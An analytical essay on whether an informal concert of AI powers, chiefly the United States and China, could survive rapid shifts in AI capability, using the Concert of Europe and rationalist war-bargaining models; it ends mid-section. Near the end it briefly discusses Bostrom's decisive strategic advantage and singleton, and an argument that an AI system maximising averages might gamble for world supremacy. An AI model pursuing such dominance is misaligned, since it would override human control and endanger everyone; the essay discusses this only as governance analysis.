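# Whether a concert of AI powers could survive rapid shifts in relative capability

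## What a concert of AI powers would be

A concert of powers is an informal arrangement in which the strongest states consult one another and limit their own conduct so that none of them threatens the vital interests of the rest. The name comes from the Concert of Europe, through which Britain, Austria, France, Russia and Prussia managed their rivalries after 1815. A concert of AI powers would apply this arrangement to frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time. Its members would be the few states able to build such systems, and each would forgo some uses of them on the understanding that the others did the same.

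No such concert exists. It is hard to know whether one could last, mainly because its members' relative capabilities could change fast. If AI systems take over much of the work of AI research, one member could quickly pull far ahead of the others, and the rough equality their agreement was based on would be gone.

### Concerts, alliances and treaties

The members of a concert are one another's most dangerous rivals, which is why they need one, whereas the members of an alliance promise to defend one another against an outsider. A concert has no binding rules or central enforcer, so if one member misbehaves, only the others can respond. This distinguishes it from a treaty organisation such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which rests on written obligations and employs inspectors to check compliance at nuclear sites.

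A concert is harder to distinguish from a bare balance of power. Under a balance, each state holds back only because the others are strong enough to stop it. Members of a concert also know the others could stop them, but they consult before they act and sometimes show restraint, which means declining an advantage they could have taken. The central question is how much of that restraint would remain once the others were no longer strong, because a concert whose restraint came entirely from the balance would end when the balance did.

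The fullest modern design is *The New Concert of Powers* by Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan (2021), published in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. Haass was then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and Kupchan is a professor at Georgetown University. They proposed a standing group of six members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, which together account for roughly 70 per cent of both world output and military spending. Membership would depend on power and influence, regardless of a state's form of government. Senior diplomats would meet year-round behind closed doors at a permanent headquarters outside the members' territory, without vetoes or formal votes. They would seek consensus and leave the United Nations and other existing bodies to carry out what they agreed.

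Members would keep the right to act alone when they thought their vital interests were at stake, but only after exploring alternatives. If one broke from the consensus, the rest would coordinate a response, and they would expel a persistent aggressor and rally against it. They would not fix the details of each response in advance. Haass and Kupchan quote a British memorandum from the original Concert that left enforcement "to arise out of the circumstances of the time and of the case". They concede in *A Concert of Powers for a Global Era*, a shorter version of their argument for Project Syndicate, that success would often mean managing threats to order without eliminating them.

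A concert of AI powers looks weakest at enforcement. Five members can plausibly check a sixth, but an AI concert would in substance have only two, perhaps with a few others included for their money or diplomatic weight. This is because the United States and China host around 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. If one of them broke away, the other would have to organise a response while losing ground. Haass and Kupchan themselves rejected a world run jointly by Washington and Beijing, partly because they thought cooperation between the two "hardly a safe bet" as a foundation for stability.

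They also presumed that no member would be a revisionist power, meaning one bent on aggression and conquest. A state might meet that condition when it joined but not later, if it came to expect that AI would give it lasting superiority.

### Proposals for an AI concert

Few proposals apply the model to AI, and those that do give little detail. Haass and Kupchan mention AI once, in a list of technologies that also includes 5G networks and virtual currencies. Kupchan has since expanded the idea into a system of several concerts, informal steering groups that would oversee global governance while each region kept its own rules. Yet in a Georgetown University interview about that work, *The global order is breaking down, but what comes next?*, he counts himself among the many professors with "scant exposure to AI".

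Specialists in AI governance have mostly used models other than a concert. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews part of that literature, lists precedents such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations bodies for civil aviation and climate science, the European physics laboratory CERN, and arms control treaties. Another review, *International AI Institutions*, sorts proposals into seven models. The one nearest to a concert is political consensus-building and norm-setting, but the review treats it as a task for a new international organisation rather than a habit of self-restraint among the leading powers.

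Several plans contain part of the idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that restricts the scale of AI training and the most dangerous research. It gives the right states the leading role, but binds them through a formal agreement with verification, meaning checks by inspection, records or hardware that each side is keeping its word. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) is further from the concert model. It proposes a Global AI Treaty Organisation that would include states, companies and civil society. Developers who broke its standards could lose the access keys that connect their systems to other software, a central power to punish that a concert lacks. The European Council on Foreign Relations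 proposes a club of "middle powers", among them the EU, Britain, Japan and India, which would pool their AI development. The club leaves out the United States and China, so it could reduce its members' dependence on them but could not settle how those two treat each other.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes a looser scheme from the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank. Governments would cooperate on four dangers: escalating cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. They would agree on which AI systems need scrutiny, test those systems before release and report serious incidents, but would still compete over chips, capital and capability. The plan is modest enough to be plausible, but it deals mostly with accidents and rogue actors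 such as terrorists, whereas a concert would have to deal with the danger that its members pose to one another.

### What the members would hold back from

Nobody has written the terms of an AI concert, so one has to infer them from these related debates. Restraint could apply to four kinds of conduct.

The most demanding commitment would be to limit the pace of development. A member could cap the size of its training runs (the computations that produce a new AI system) or stay out of certain lines of research. Governments have begun to use similar measures of size. GCSP reports that South Korean rules and a Chinese framework both include reference points near 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic steps in a training run. But these thresholds only identify systems for closer attention, and states are free to exceed them. Turning them into caps would be a much larger concession.

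Military use is a second field, with a small recent example. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An outsider would find it very hard to tell whether a state was following such a rule inside its own command system. Chatham House (2026) writes more generally that geopolitical rivals "cannot trust mutual constraints on military capabilities".

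Members would also have to refrain from sabotage, which could range from a cyberattack on a rival's training run to a missile strike on a data centre. This promise would most restrict the lagging member, the state behind in frontier AI, because it has the stronger motive to slow the other down. The leading member would be more restricted by a promise not to coerce, since it can put pressure on states that depend on its AI systems by cutting off their access, without using weapons. The European Council on Foreign Relations argues that the United States has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, a close ally.

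*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses "restraint" more narrowly, to mean that the United States would choose not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if its AI systems would let it do so easily. A state could keep that promise while building as fast as it liked. An agreement on pace, by contrast, is meant to prevent any state from gaining such dangerous superiority, and gives little guidance on how a state should behave if it gains it anyway.

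### When one member speeds up

Suppose two states, A and B, are equally capable in AI. They agree not to train any system above a certain size or attack each other's data centres. Then A finds that its existing systems, which are within the size limit, can do enough of its research to double its pace, while B's pace stays the same.

After a year, A has made two years' progress at the old pace and B has made one. A passed B's present position six months ago, so by that measure it leads by six months. But B needs another twelve months to reach A's present position, and A will have moved on by then. If A's research speed stays at double the old rate, the gap grows steadily. It grows faster still if each new generation of A's AI systems speeds up the research again, a process called recursive improvement. Patell and Guest have something like it in mind when they warn that a small initial lead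 might compound into a much larger one. A has broken no promise, because the two states limited the size of training runs and A's advantage came from somewhere else.

A lead measured in months does not show what the leading state can do with it. Strategists most fear a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough superiority to impose one's will on all rivals and to keep that position. Patell and Guest think it "not at all clear" that AI could provide one. Rivals can retaliate even when they are losing, and the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below a disastrous level, which would require meeting several difficult technical conditions at once. Foreign governments may still fear such an advantage long before anyone knows whether it is possible, and if they do, they will act on that fear.

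Either A or B could now cause the arrangement to fail. When the two were equally capable, A kept to the limits partly because B could respond to any breach with one of its own. Once B can no longer do so, A might lift the cap on its training runs or make demands it would never have made of an equal.

B may also launch a preventive attack, using force now to stop A from becoming stronger later. If B's leaders believe that in two years they will be unable to resist A's demands, their best time to use force is now. B could also act less openly, through deniable sabotage or a secret training run above the agreed size. It may take any of these steps even while A is keeping all its promises and intends to continue.

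These two failures call for different evidence. A's restraint would depend on what it stood to gain or lose by dominating B, while B's decision to strike would depend on what it believed about A and whether a strike could work. Even if A were entirely sincere, it might fail to convince B. The two failures can also reinforce each other. If A expects sabotage, it has reason to hurry and hide its work, which will look to B like the start of a bid for dominance.

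### Where matters stand

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes plans for the two countries to exchange testing methods and warn each other of serious incidents. These plans do not amount to a concert because they don't limit how fast either state builds. In November, Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that he would not allow anything "to control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

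There are four main positions on whether restraint could outlast a rapid shift in capability. The pessimistic one is that the shift would break any concert, because a promise made between equals cannot bind a state that has become strong enough to ignore it, and its rivals can foresee this. Others answer that even a state far ahead would gain from restraint, since its rivals could still do it grave harm and the damage from a war with them would outweigh the benefits of dominance. Patell and Guest explore the possibility that the leading state could bind itself in advance by making a later betrayal very damaging to itself or even impossible. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that monitoring can sustain limits while each side can detect a secret advance and respond in time, but that the time available shrinks as computing power grows.

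## Whether the Concert of Europe depended on parity and slow change

The pessimistic view of an AI concert assumes that a concert needs members of roughly equal strength whose relative power changes slowly. The Concert of Europe is the best test of this assumption because no other concert lasted. Jervis, in *From Balance to Concert* (1985), identifies only two others, in 1919–20 and 1945–46, and acknowledges that even these may not count as concerts.

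The Concert of Europe did not depend on parity. Its five powers were very unequal when they founded it, yet they did not fight one another for almost forty years. They had fought one another twenty times in the century before, according to a count by the political scientist Kalevi Holsti, cited in *Territory and Commitment* (Slantchev 2005). Whether the Concert depended on slow change is harder to test, since no member's strength changed suddenly during those forty years.

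### Five unequal powers

In 1816 Russia had about 800,000 soldiers, 52 per cent of the five powers' total. Britain had 255,000 (17 per cent), Austria 220,000 (14 per cent), and France and Prussia 132,000 and 130,000 (just under 9 per cent each).

These counts exaggerate Russia's lead on land, because much of its army was unready for war, and they leave out Britain's lead at sea. In late 1814, when the powers came close to war over Poland and Saxony, French delegates estimated the Austrian and Russian forces at about 300,000 men each and the Prussian force at half that (Rendall 2006, *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe*).

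The Correlates of War project, a standard source of data on conflict, uses a broader index that averages a state's shares of total population, urban population, iron and steel output, energy use, soldiers and military spending. This index measures Britain's industrial strength better than a count of soldiers does. But it leaves out geography, which protected Russia from most threats in Europe, and a state's willingness to use its strength, which changed faster than strength itself when the Concert broke down.

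The peace settlement of 1814–15 reflected these inequalities. Tsar Alexander I got most of the Duchy of Warsaw, over Austrian and British objections, because his army already occupied it. "Let them drive me out if they can!" he told the French envoy, Talleyrand. Britain kept naval rights and colonial questions off the agenda. Prussia wanted all of Saxony but got only part of it and some land on the Rhine. France lost little territory despite its defeat, though the victors surrounded it with stronger neighbours. Russia and Britain, the two strongest states, therefore got most of what they wanted, and the others got terms they could accept.

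### Belgium, 1830 to 1839

One of those stronger neighbours was an enlarged Dutch kingdom that included Belgium. In 1830, soon after a revolution in Paris put Louis-Philippe on the French throne, the Belgians rebelled against King William, and in October they declared independence. Either Russia or France could have started a European war over Belgium. Tsar Nicholas I, Alexander's successor, wanted to put down the revolt and began mobilising troops, while France had a chance to annex territory it had lost in 1815.

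Russian troops could reach Belgium only through Prussia, which did not want to help. France had warned that it would resist any intervention, and the Prussians knew that most of the fighting would fall to them. In late November the Russian army had to turn to a revolt in Warsaw. Rendall adds that Prussia's king detested war and that his officials did not expect the public to support one, so Prussia might have stayed out even if its chances had been better. France also held back, because its government expected that annexing much of Belgium would mean war with all of Europe.

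The five powers met in London, where each promised to seek no territory or exclusive influence in Belgium. They decided to separate Belgium from the Netherlands and sent an ultimatum to the Dutch king, William, in January 1831, then another to the Belgians. Louis-Philippe of France refused a Belgian proposal to make his second son king, and the throne went to Leopold of Saxe-Coburg.

William's army attacked Belgium in August. France sent troops to drive it out without first consulting the other powers, who approved on condition that the French then leave. France tried to keep a small piece of territory, but when Britain objected, it settled for the demolition of several border forts. In late 1832 French troops returned to force the Dutch out of Antwerp, supported by a British naval blockade, and started for home three days after the Dutch surrendered. William took several more years to accept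 his loss. The final settlement of 1839 made Belgium permanently neutral, so that neither France nor Prussia could use it against the other.

The powers could get this result without acting as one. Each time, the states with the most at stake blocked the move they feared, and the rest consented or stood aside. Even Russia, which had the largest army in Europe, could do little without a weaker neighbour's permission.

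### A gain Russia gave up

Fear of the other powers explains what Russia did in 1829 less completely. The Greeks had risen against the Ottoman Empire in 1821, and Russia, which had its own quarrels with the Ottomans, prepared for war. Alexander decided against it, partly to preserve unity among the powers. Nicholas succeeded him in 1825 and was more willing to use force. In 1827 Russia, Britain and France agreed to press for Greek autonomy and promised one another not to seek territory or special advantage from it. Their fleets then destroyed an Ottoman and Egyptian fleet at Navarino in an unplanned battle. The sultan declared a holy war, and Russia invaded in April 1828.

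By the summer of 1829 Russian troops were approaching Constantinople. The British and French ambassadors there prepared to call in their fleets, but neither government wanted a confrontation, and France even proposed dividing up the Ottoman Empire. Russia's ministers in London reported that Britain had made no preparations to stop Russia and that Austria was no more able to do so. The Russian foreign minister, Nesselrode, later told Tsar Nicholas I that "a single word" from the tsar would have ended the Ottoman Empire.

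Nicholas made peace instead. Russia took some modest territory on its Asian frontier and occupied two Ottoman provinces for several years, but let the empire survive. Rendall explains the decision using internal Russian papers, which are better evidence than public statements because officials had less reason to posture in them. A memorandum written for a high-level committee argued that Russia needed secure borders more than additional land. Officials also thought that a weak neighbour under Russian influence was preferable to whatever might replace it. If the empire collapsed, Russia would have to share the remains with the other powers, and Nesselrode expected that "combinations" would in time form against Russia and lead to a general war.

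Slantchev instead thinks Russia held back because a victory over the Ottomans would have destroyed a European order that suited Russia, and he gives little weight to fear of a hostile coalition. The two motives overlap, since the order would have collapsed because the other powers turned against Russia. But Nesselrode's reasoning depended on a long future in which those powers could recover and combine. A state that expected AI to give it a decisive strategic advantage would lack that reason for restraint.

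### Why the powers held back

Scholars disagree about where this restraint came from. Jervis starts from the Prisoners' Dilemma, a model in which each of two players does better by exploiting the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperation can last if the temptation to cheat is small enough. Jervis argues that a long war against a state trying to dominate the rest reduces that temptation. The victors dread another such war, so conflict with one another looks worse. They also value cooperation more because they still need it to contain the old enemy. A state that exploits a partner gains less because the others will oppose it, and the victim loses less because it can expect their help.

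The powers' diplomatic habits made cheating harder still. They met often, negotiated jointly with outsiders such as the Ottomans, and signed promises, as they did over Greece and Belgium. They sometimes told one another their plans even when they expected objections, so a state could learn how the others would react before it committed itself.

Equality plays almost no part in this explanation. Jervis lists rough equality among the conditions for a balance of power, but sets it aside because it does not help explain why a concert replaced the balance. The number of powers matters more, because a victim of aggression can expect outside help only if there are more than two major states. An AI concert of two powers would not meet that condition.

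Jervis's theory also implies that concerts form only after a war against a would-be hegemon and weaken as memories of that war fade. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, points out that Jervis bases his definition on the nineteenth-century case, which appears to rule out building a concert to avoid such a war. Slantchev doubts that war exhaustion was so important, because other great wars, such as those that ended in 1648 and 1763, did not make states give up force.

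Schroeder's *Did the Vienna Settlement Rest on a Balance of Power?* (1992) treats inequality among the powers as central to the settlement. In his account, Britain dominated western Europe and Russia the east, and "nothing prevented" the two from combining to impose their will on the rest. The other states could tolerate this dominance because Britain and Russia seldom used their full strength and left them smaller spheres of influence. Schroeder believes statesmen had learned from the Napoleonic Wars to respect shared rules and one another's rights. Gruner (1992) replied that the settlement was a balance, carefully built among states of different size and power, with checks against abuse.

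Slantchev agrees with Schroeder that the powers were unequal, but thinks that Schroeder's claim of a change of heart among them describes their new restraint without explaining it. He argues that the powers wanted much the same things as before 1815, and that the new borders made restraint the better way to get them. Britain and Russia were satisfied with those borders. France and Prussia were less so, but any land they might take mattered to some group of states strong enough to stop them. For the threat of resistance to work, those states had to have an interest in carrying it out and be able to do serious damage.

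France learned in 1840 that the other four powers would act together against it. It backed Mehemet Ali, the ruler of Egypt, when he tried to keep northern Syria, while the other four ordered him to withdraw. The French government began to rearm and hoped to win concessions, but its own ministers admitted that the country was not ready for war. Louis-Philippe removed his prime minister, and France gave way.

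Rendall finds it odd that Slantchev denies the Concert was a balance of power, since Slantchev's own account relies heavily on blocking coalitions. They disagree partly over what the term means. Slantchev means that no coalition of the central European powers could threaten Russia or Britain, whereas Rendall means that fear of the other powers influenced even Russia's actions. Rendall thinks the balance restrained France most, and that cautious leaders and domestic politics made the powers easy to deter.

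Korina Kagan is more sceptical than any of them. In *The Myth of the European Concert* (1997/98) she examined the crises over the Ottoman Empire between 1821 and 1841, when the powers were often neither cooperative nor friendly. If the Concert was a myth, the powers were pursuing their own interests and describing them in loftier language. Her view partly fits the events of 1829, when Russia fought a war of its own and stopped where it thought further gains would do it more harm than good. It is also a useful warning against treating every concession as proof of goodwill. But states can follow rules out of self-interest, and the promises made in London gave the powers an agreed standard for judging whether France was keeping its word in Belgium.

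The evidence fits Slantchev's account best for the weaker powers, which faced real opposition whenever they tested the borders. Explaining Russia's restraint also requires Rendall's point about its leaders, because a more ambitious tsar might have taken the opportunity Russia had in 1829.

### From 1848 to 1871

Revolutions in 1848 changed governments across Europe but left the borders of 1815 largely in place. France's new republic renounced the 1815 treaties but did not try to take back territory. Russia sent an army to help Austria defeat rebels in Hungary and then withdrew it. When Prussia backed a revolt against Danish rule in the duchy of Schleswig, Russia, with British and French support, warned it not to invade Denmark, and the Prussian king sought an armistice. Prussia then tried to organise a union of German states under its leadership but backed down in 1850 after Austria mobilised.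 New leaders and aims strained the Concert, but threats from other powers still restrained Prussia. The lasting damage to the Concert came through France, where the upheaval brought Louis Napoleon, later Emperor Napoleon III, to power.

Napoleon III wanted to overturn the settlement of 1815, and Slantchev argues that he saw a way to do it by turning Russia, its strongest supporter, against it. He used a dispute over the protection of Christians in the Ottoman Empire, which the settlement did not cover. Tsar Nicholas I misjudged how the other powers would respond. His earlier war against the Ottomans had met little resistance, and he may have expected Austria to repay his help in Hungary. Russian troops entered Ottoman territory in July 1853, and Britain and France went to war with Russia the following year. Austria refused to fight alongside them but forced the Russians out of the provinces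 they had occupied, antagonising both sides.

Shifting power did not cause the Crimean War. Rendall notes that the balance of power had not changed much beforehand, whether one blames Nicholas's stubbornness, politics in Britain and France, or Ottoman intrigue. The war resulted from leaders and their aims, together with a gap in the original settlement that left two of its strongest members free to come into conflict.

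Defeat in the Crimean War exposed the weakness of Russia's economy and army, and the peace treaty barred it from keeping a fleet in the Black Sea. Russia turned to reform at home and wanted to undo the treaty, so it no longer had much reason to defend the borders of 1815. Slantchev argues that the Concert's worst weakness was that it had always depended on Russia more than Russia depended on it.

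In 1859 France joined the Italian kingdom of Sardinia in a war against Austria. The war served Napoleon's aims, and he could risk it because of Russia's withdrawal. The effect of that withdrawal is easiest to see in Schleswig, where Denmark again tried to tighten its control in the 1860s. Russia had stopped Prussia with a threat in the first crisis, but it made none in 1864, and Prussia and Austria drove the Danes out. The comparison is imperfect because Prussia also had a more aggressive leader by then, Otto von Bismarck. His predecessors in 1830 had not wanted to unite Germany by force.

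A shift in power contributed to Prussia's victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Prussia built its industry on coal from the Rhineland territories it had received as a poor substitute for Saxony, and nobody at Vienna had foreseen their value. Slantchev suspects that the Concert could not have contained Prussia for much longer even without the Crimean War. Bismarck's aims also determined how Prussia used its new strength, and Russia's absence removed an important obstacle. Because all three factors were present at once, it is hard to say which mattered most.

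### Inequality and speed

The European record shows fairly clearly that a concert can last among very unequal states if the strongest are satisfied and the terms roughly match what each member could gain by fighting. Negotiators can allow for inequality that everyone can see at the start, as they did when they let Russia keep most of Poland. But no European power was strong enough to disregard the rest. Britain and Russia were rivals in the East, and Russia still had to worry about a coalition forming later. The Concert's survival is therefore little evidence that a concert could last if one state had nothing to fear from the others, even in combination.

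There is much less evidence about speed. The Concert survived sudden changes of government in 1830 and 1848, but those did not suddenly make one member far stronger than the rest. The largest shift in capability, Prussia's rise, took about half a century. Even that slow rise made Prussia too strong for a settlement based on fixed territory, so slow change does not guarantee survival. Europe had no fast shift in capability between 1815 and 1871, so the period does not show whether a concert could survive one. The fastest damaging change was in Russia's aims. Within three years of entering Ottoman territory, Russia went from being the settlement's strongest defender to wanting to revise it.

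## The case that a rapid shift would break a concert

The argument that a fast shift in capability would destroy a concert therefore has to rest mostly on theory. Most of that theory comes from the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell, who developed it to explain why wars happen. Their work explains why the lagging member might attack. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about what a sudden lead in AI would allow, gives reasons why the leading member might stop holding back. The concert could fail in this way even if no government were aggressive or badly informed.

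### A bargain that both sides want but cannot keep

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states go to war when they could bargain instead. War is destructive, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or influence it is likely to produce. Fearon describes two obstacles to such an agreement. The first is that each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff. The second is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it, and no authority stands above them to enforce it.

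A state whose power is growing would like to promise its rival that it will not exploit its future strength, because the promise would prevent an attack now, and the rival would like to accept. But once the growing state is stronger, it can demand more, and the rival will then do better to give in than to fight. Both can see this in advance, so the rival cannot rely on the promise. Fearon stresses that the weakening state may attack to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it does not expect to be invaded.

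Fearon's example is Austria and Germany before 1914. A stronger Russia would have pushed harder in the Balkans even if it never meant to attack anyone, and a Russian promise to hold back would have been so hard to enforce that it was not worth making. Fearon thinks fear of this made Germany much more willing to risk a world war, though he doesn't claim that it caused the First World War by itself.

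In an AI concert, the lagging member could believe everything the leading member said about its present intentions and still expect it to behave differently once the gap had grown. Consultation, which is most of what a concert does, doesn't solve this problem, because the problem arises in Fearon's model even though the states understand each other's motives perfectly.

Better information can even bring a war closer. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in 1939, which moved towards war as it became more certain of Hitler's aims and concluded that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy him. If AI powers exchanged test results, the results might likewise confirm the lagging member's worst fear.

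Powell also shows that commitment problems that look different have the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. If attacking first brings an advantage, a state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to do so, which amounts to a shift in power towards the rival. Fearon doubts that such an advantage often causes war by itself, since European leaders in 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. The advantage still leaves less room for agreement. Cyberattacks on data centres might also reward whoever attacks first.

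Bargaining over a source of strength creates the same trouble, because each concession weakens the side that makes it. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. The members of an AI concert would bargain over chips, data centres and research. A state that accepted a cap on any of these could have a weaker position when the terms were next discussed.

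According to Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. Suppose war would destroy a tenth of what the states are contesting. If both care a great deal about the future, a fall of just over 11 percentage points in one side's chance of winning is enough to make it fight. If war would destroy half, no fall is large enough. The case for pessimism therefore depends as much on how destructive war would be as on the size of the shift.

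### The lagging member's choice

A small model based on Powell's reasoning shows how these quantities are related. The numbers in it and in the later calculations are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

State A leads in AI and state B lags. In every period they contest a prize worth 1, which could represent the power to set the terms of trade, security and AI development. Each state values next period's prize at *d* times this period's. With *d* = 0.9, the stream of prizes is worth 1/(1 − *d*) = 10.

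B wins a war with probability *p* if it fights now and *p'* if it waits one period, and the winner keeps the prize permanently. War also lowers B's payoff by *a* and A's by *b* in every later period. Fearon treats the damage from war as a one-time loss. Powell objects that, for a patient state, a one-time loss is trivial compared with a prize that lasts forever, so the damage here is lasting too.

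If B fights now, it can expect *p* − *a* per period, or (*p* − *a*)/(1 − *d*) in total. To prevent the attack, A must offer at least that much. In the present period the most A can give is the entire prize, worth 1. From the next period on, A could get 1 − *p'* − *b* per period by fighting, so it will never settle for less, and any promise to do so would be empty. That leaves at most *p'* + *b* per period for B. A's best credible offer is therefore worth 1 + *d*(*p'* + *b*)/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* shows that no offer can satisfy B if

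*p* − *a* > (1 − *d*) + *d*(*p'* + *b*).

Suppose A and B are evenly matched today (*p* = 0.5), war would cost each of them 0.05 per period, and A's automated research is about to cut B's chance of winning to 0.2. A war now is worth 4.5 to B. The most A can credibly offer is the whole prize this period and a quarter of it in every later period, which is worth 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25, so B attacks. Both sides would do better with a permanent equal split, which is worth 5 to each, than with war, which is worth 4.5. But A would not keep accepting 0.5 per period when it could soon get 0.75 by fighting.

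The answer changes a great deal with the cost of war. In these three cases *d* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.5.

| Case | B's cost (*a*) | A's cost (*b*) | B attacks if *p'* falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| War is cheap for both | 0.05 | 0.05 | about 0.34 |
| War is ruinous for both | 0.3 | 0.3 | never |
| War is ruinous for B, but A can later fight at no cost | 0.3 | 0 | about 0.11 |

When war is ruinous for both, B gets only 2 from attacking. Even if waiting reduced B's chance of victory to zero, A would still have reason to leave it 0.3 of the prize per period to avoid the damage of war, which makes A's best offer worth 3.7. If A could fight at no cost, it would no longer have that reason. A lead in AI could therefore threaten a concert in two ways, by lowering B's chance of winning and by protecting A from harm. The second may be more dangerous, because nuclear retaliation now makes war between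 great powers ruinous for both.

The table's assumption that A gives B everything A saves by avoiding a war favors the concert. This happens in Powell's model because the weakening state makes the offers. In Fearon's model the rising state makes them, and it gives its rival just enough to prevent an attack. If A bargains that hard, B attacks in the second and third cases whenever *p'* falls below about 0.41, and in the first whenever it falls below about 0.44. So even the prospect of ruin deters B only if B can expect a share of what peace saves.

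B also has a commitment problem. If B could bind itself to fight in the next period rather than accept worse terms, A would gain no leverage from its new strength, and B would have no need to attack today. But A knows that when the next period comes, giving in will hurt B less than fighting.

### The leading member's choice

The leading member may break the agreement before the lagging member makes this calculation. Between equals, fear of what the other will do next can prevent that. Suppose that in each period A and B can either hold back or advance. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both advance, each gets 1. A state that advances alone gets 5 in that period. These payoffs follow the pattern of the Prisoners' Dilemma, the model Jervis used to explain the Concert of Europe.

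Suppose B responds to any advance by A by racing forever. With *d* = 0.9, holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to A. If A breaks the agreement, it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + 9 = 14. A therefore holds back without being forced to.

Now let there be a probability *q* that the advance gives A a permanent and decisive advantage. In that event A goes on getting 5 in every period, because B can no longer answer. Otherwise the two race as before. The value of advancing becomes

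5 + 45*q* + 9(1 − *q*) = 14 + 36*q*.

Holding back is worth at least as much only if 14 + 36*q* ≤ 30, so *q* must be at most 16/36, or about 0.44.

Patience usually sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it helps little here because a patient state gives more weight to long-term dominance as well as to long-term punishment. The general limit on *q* is 1 − 1/(2*d*), so even a state that valued the distant future almost as highly as the present would break the agreement once *q* rose above a half.

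Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to a gunfight. Tit-for-tat cannot keep them safe, however long they expect to share the town, because a dead gunslinger cannot shoot back. Such strategies require the victim to survive with enough strength to retaliate. In an AI concert, the victim could survive as a country but lose the ability to punish, and tit-for-tat would then fail for the same reason.

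A good reputation loses its value for a similar reason. States often keep inconvenient promises because other governments would otherwise refuse to trade, share intelligence or sign agreements with them. A state that expects to need its partners for decades has a lot to lose by cheating one of them. If its AI systems were about to make those partners unnecessary, it would have much less to lose. Its partners could also predict little from its long record of good behaviour, because it built that record while it still needed them.

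This can weaken the agreement well before anyone has escaped punishment. B holds back today partly in return for A's restraint in later years. If B expects that restraint to end, it has less reason to comply now, and a secret training run starts to look prudent. A's current beliefs about *q* may hardly matter, because B has to worry about what a future government of A will believe after another few generations of AI systems.

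### Whether an advance could be decisive

The argument so far does not include an estimate of *q*. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that very fast improvement in one project's AI could give that project a decisive strategic advantage, which it might use to form what he called a singleton, a single power with no rival able to challenge it. A state in that position would have no coalition to fear, unlike Russia in 1829.

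Bostrom's main historical comparison is with the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and did not use them to dominate the world. Ben Walker's *Superintelligent takeover*, a *Dialogue* magazine article on Bostrom's chapter, attributes this to "quintessentially human considerations" that might not restrain an AI system. One of these is risk aversion. Drawing on Bostrom, a commenter on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on the same chapter, argued that the United States would probably have refused a gamble with even odds of world supremacy or destruction. An AI system that maximized the average outcome might have accepted it.

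The limit of 0.44 in the repeated game also assumes that A cares only about averages. A government that feared the bad outcomes more than it wanted dominance would hold back at higher values of *q*. Bostrom's contrast between people and machines weakens the case for a concert only to the extent that governments let AI systems make or heavily shape the decision. While cautious officials remain in charge, the nuclear precedent somewhat supports the case for a concert.

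In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. But he doubted that such changes were likely, and without them he saw little reason to think AI exceptional. He noted that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still have only a modest share of world output even if it became 10,000 times more productive. He also thought that other actors were more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets than to let the firm seize theirs.

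That objection is strong against the idea of a small laboratory taking over the world, but weaker in the case of the United States or China. Each begins with a large share of the world economy and its own armed forces, so it needs a much smaller jump in capability. Outsiders also cannot confiscate its data centres without starting the war that the concert was meant to prevent.

Christiano allowed for another route, in which AI research suddenly became far more important than other resources. An organisation with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could then hold 90 per cent, because everything else had lost value. A state that had invested in AI research might gain in the same way over one that had invested in steel or tanks.

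Rivals also affect what counts as decisive. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. If B's own AI systems keep improving, A needs a larger absolute advance to overpower it, and if A's methods reach B quickly, *q* may stay low even while A keeps the lead. It seems safest to take from Bostrom only that a sudden and very large lead could raise *q* past the point where restraint is worthwhile, since he gives no reason to think that every lead would.

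### Slow shifts can cause war too

Slowing AI down might not solve the problem, because even a fairly slow shift in power can cause a war if it persists. Krainin (2015) found this in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, using a model in which power can shift over any number of periods, whereas the simplest versions have a single jump. He also found that the war may come only after a delay.

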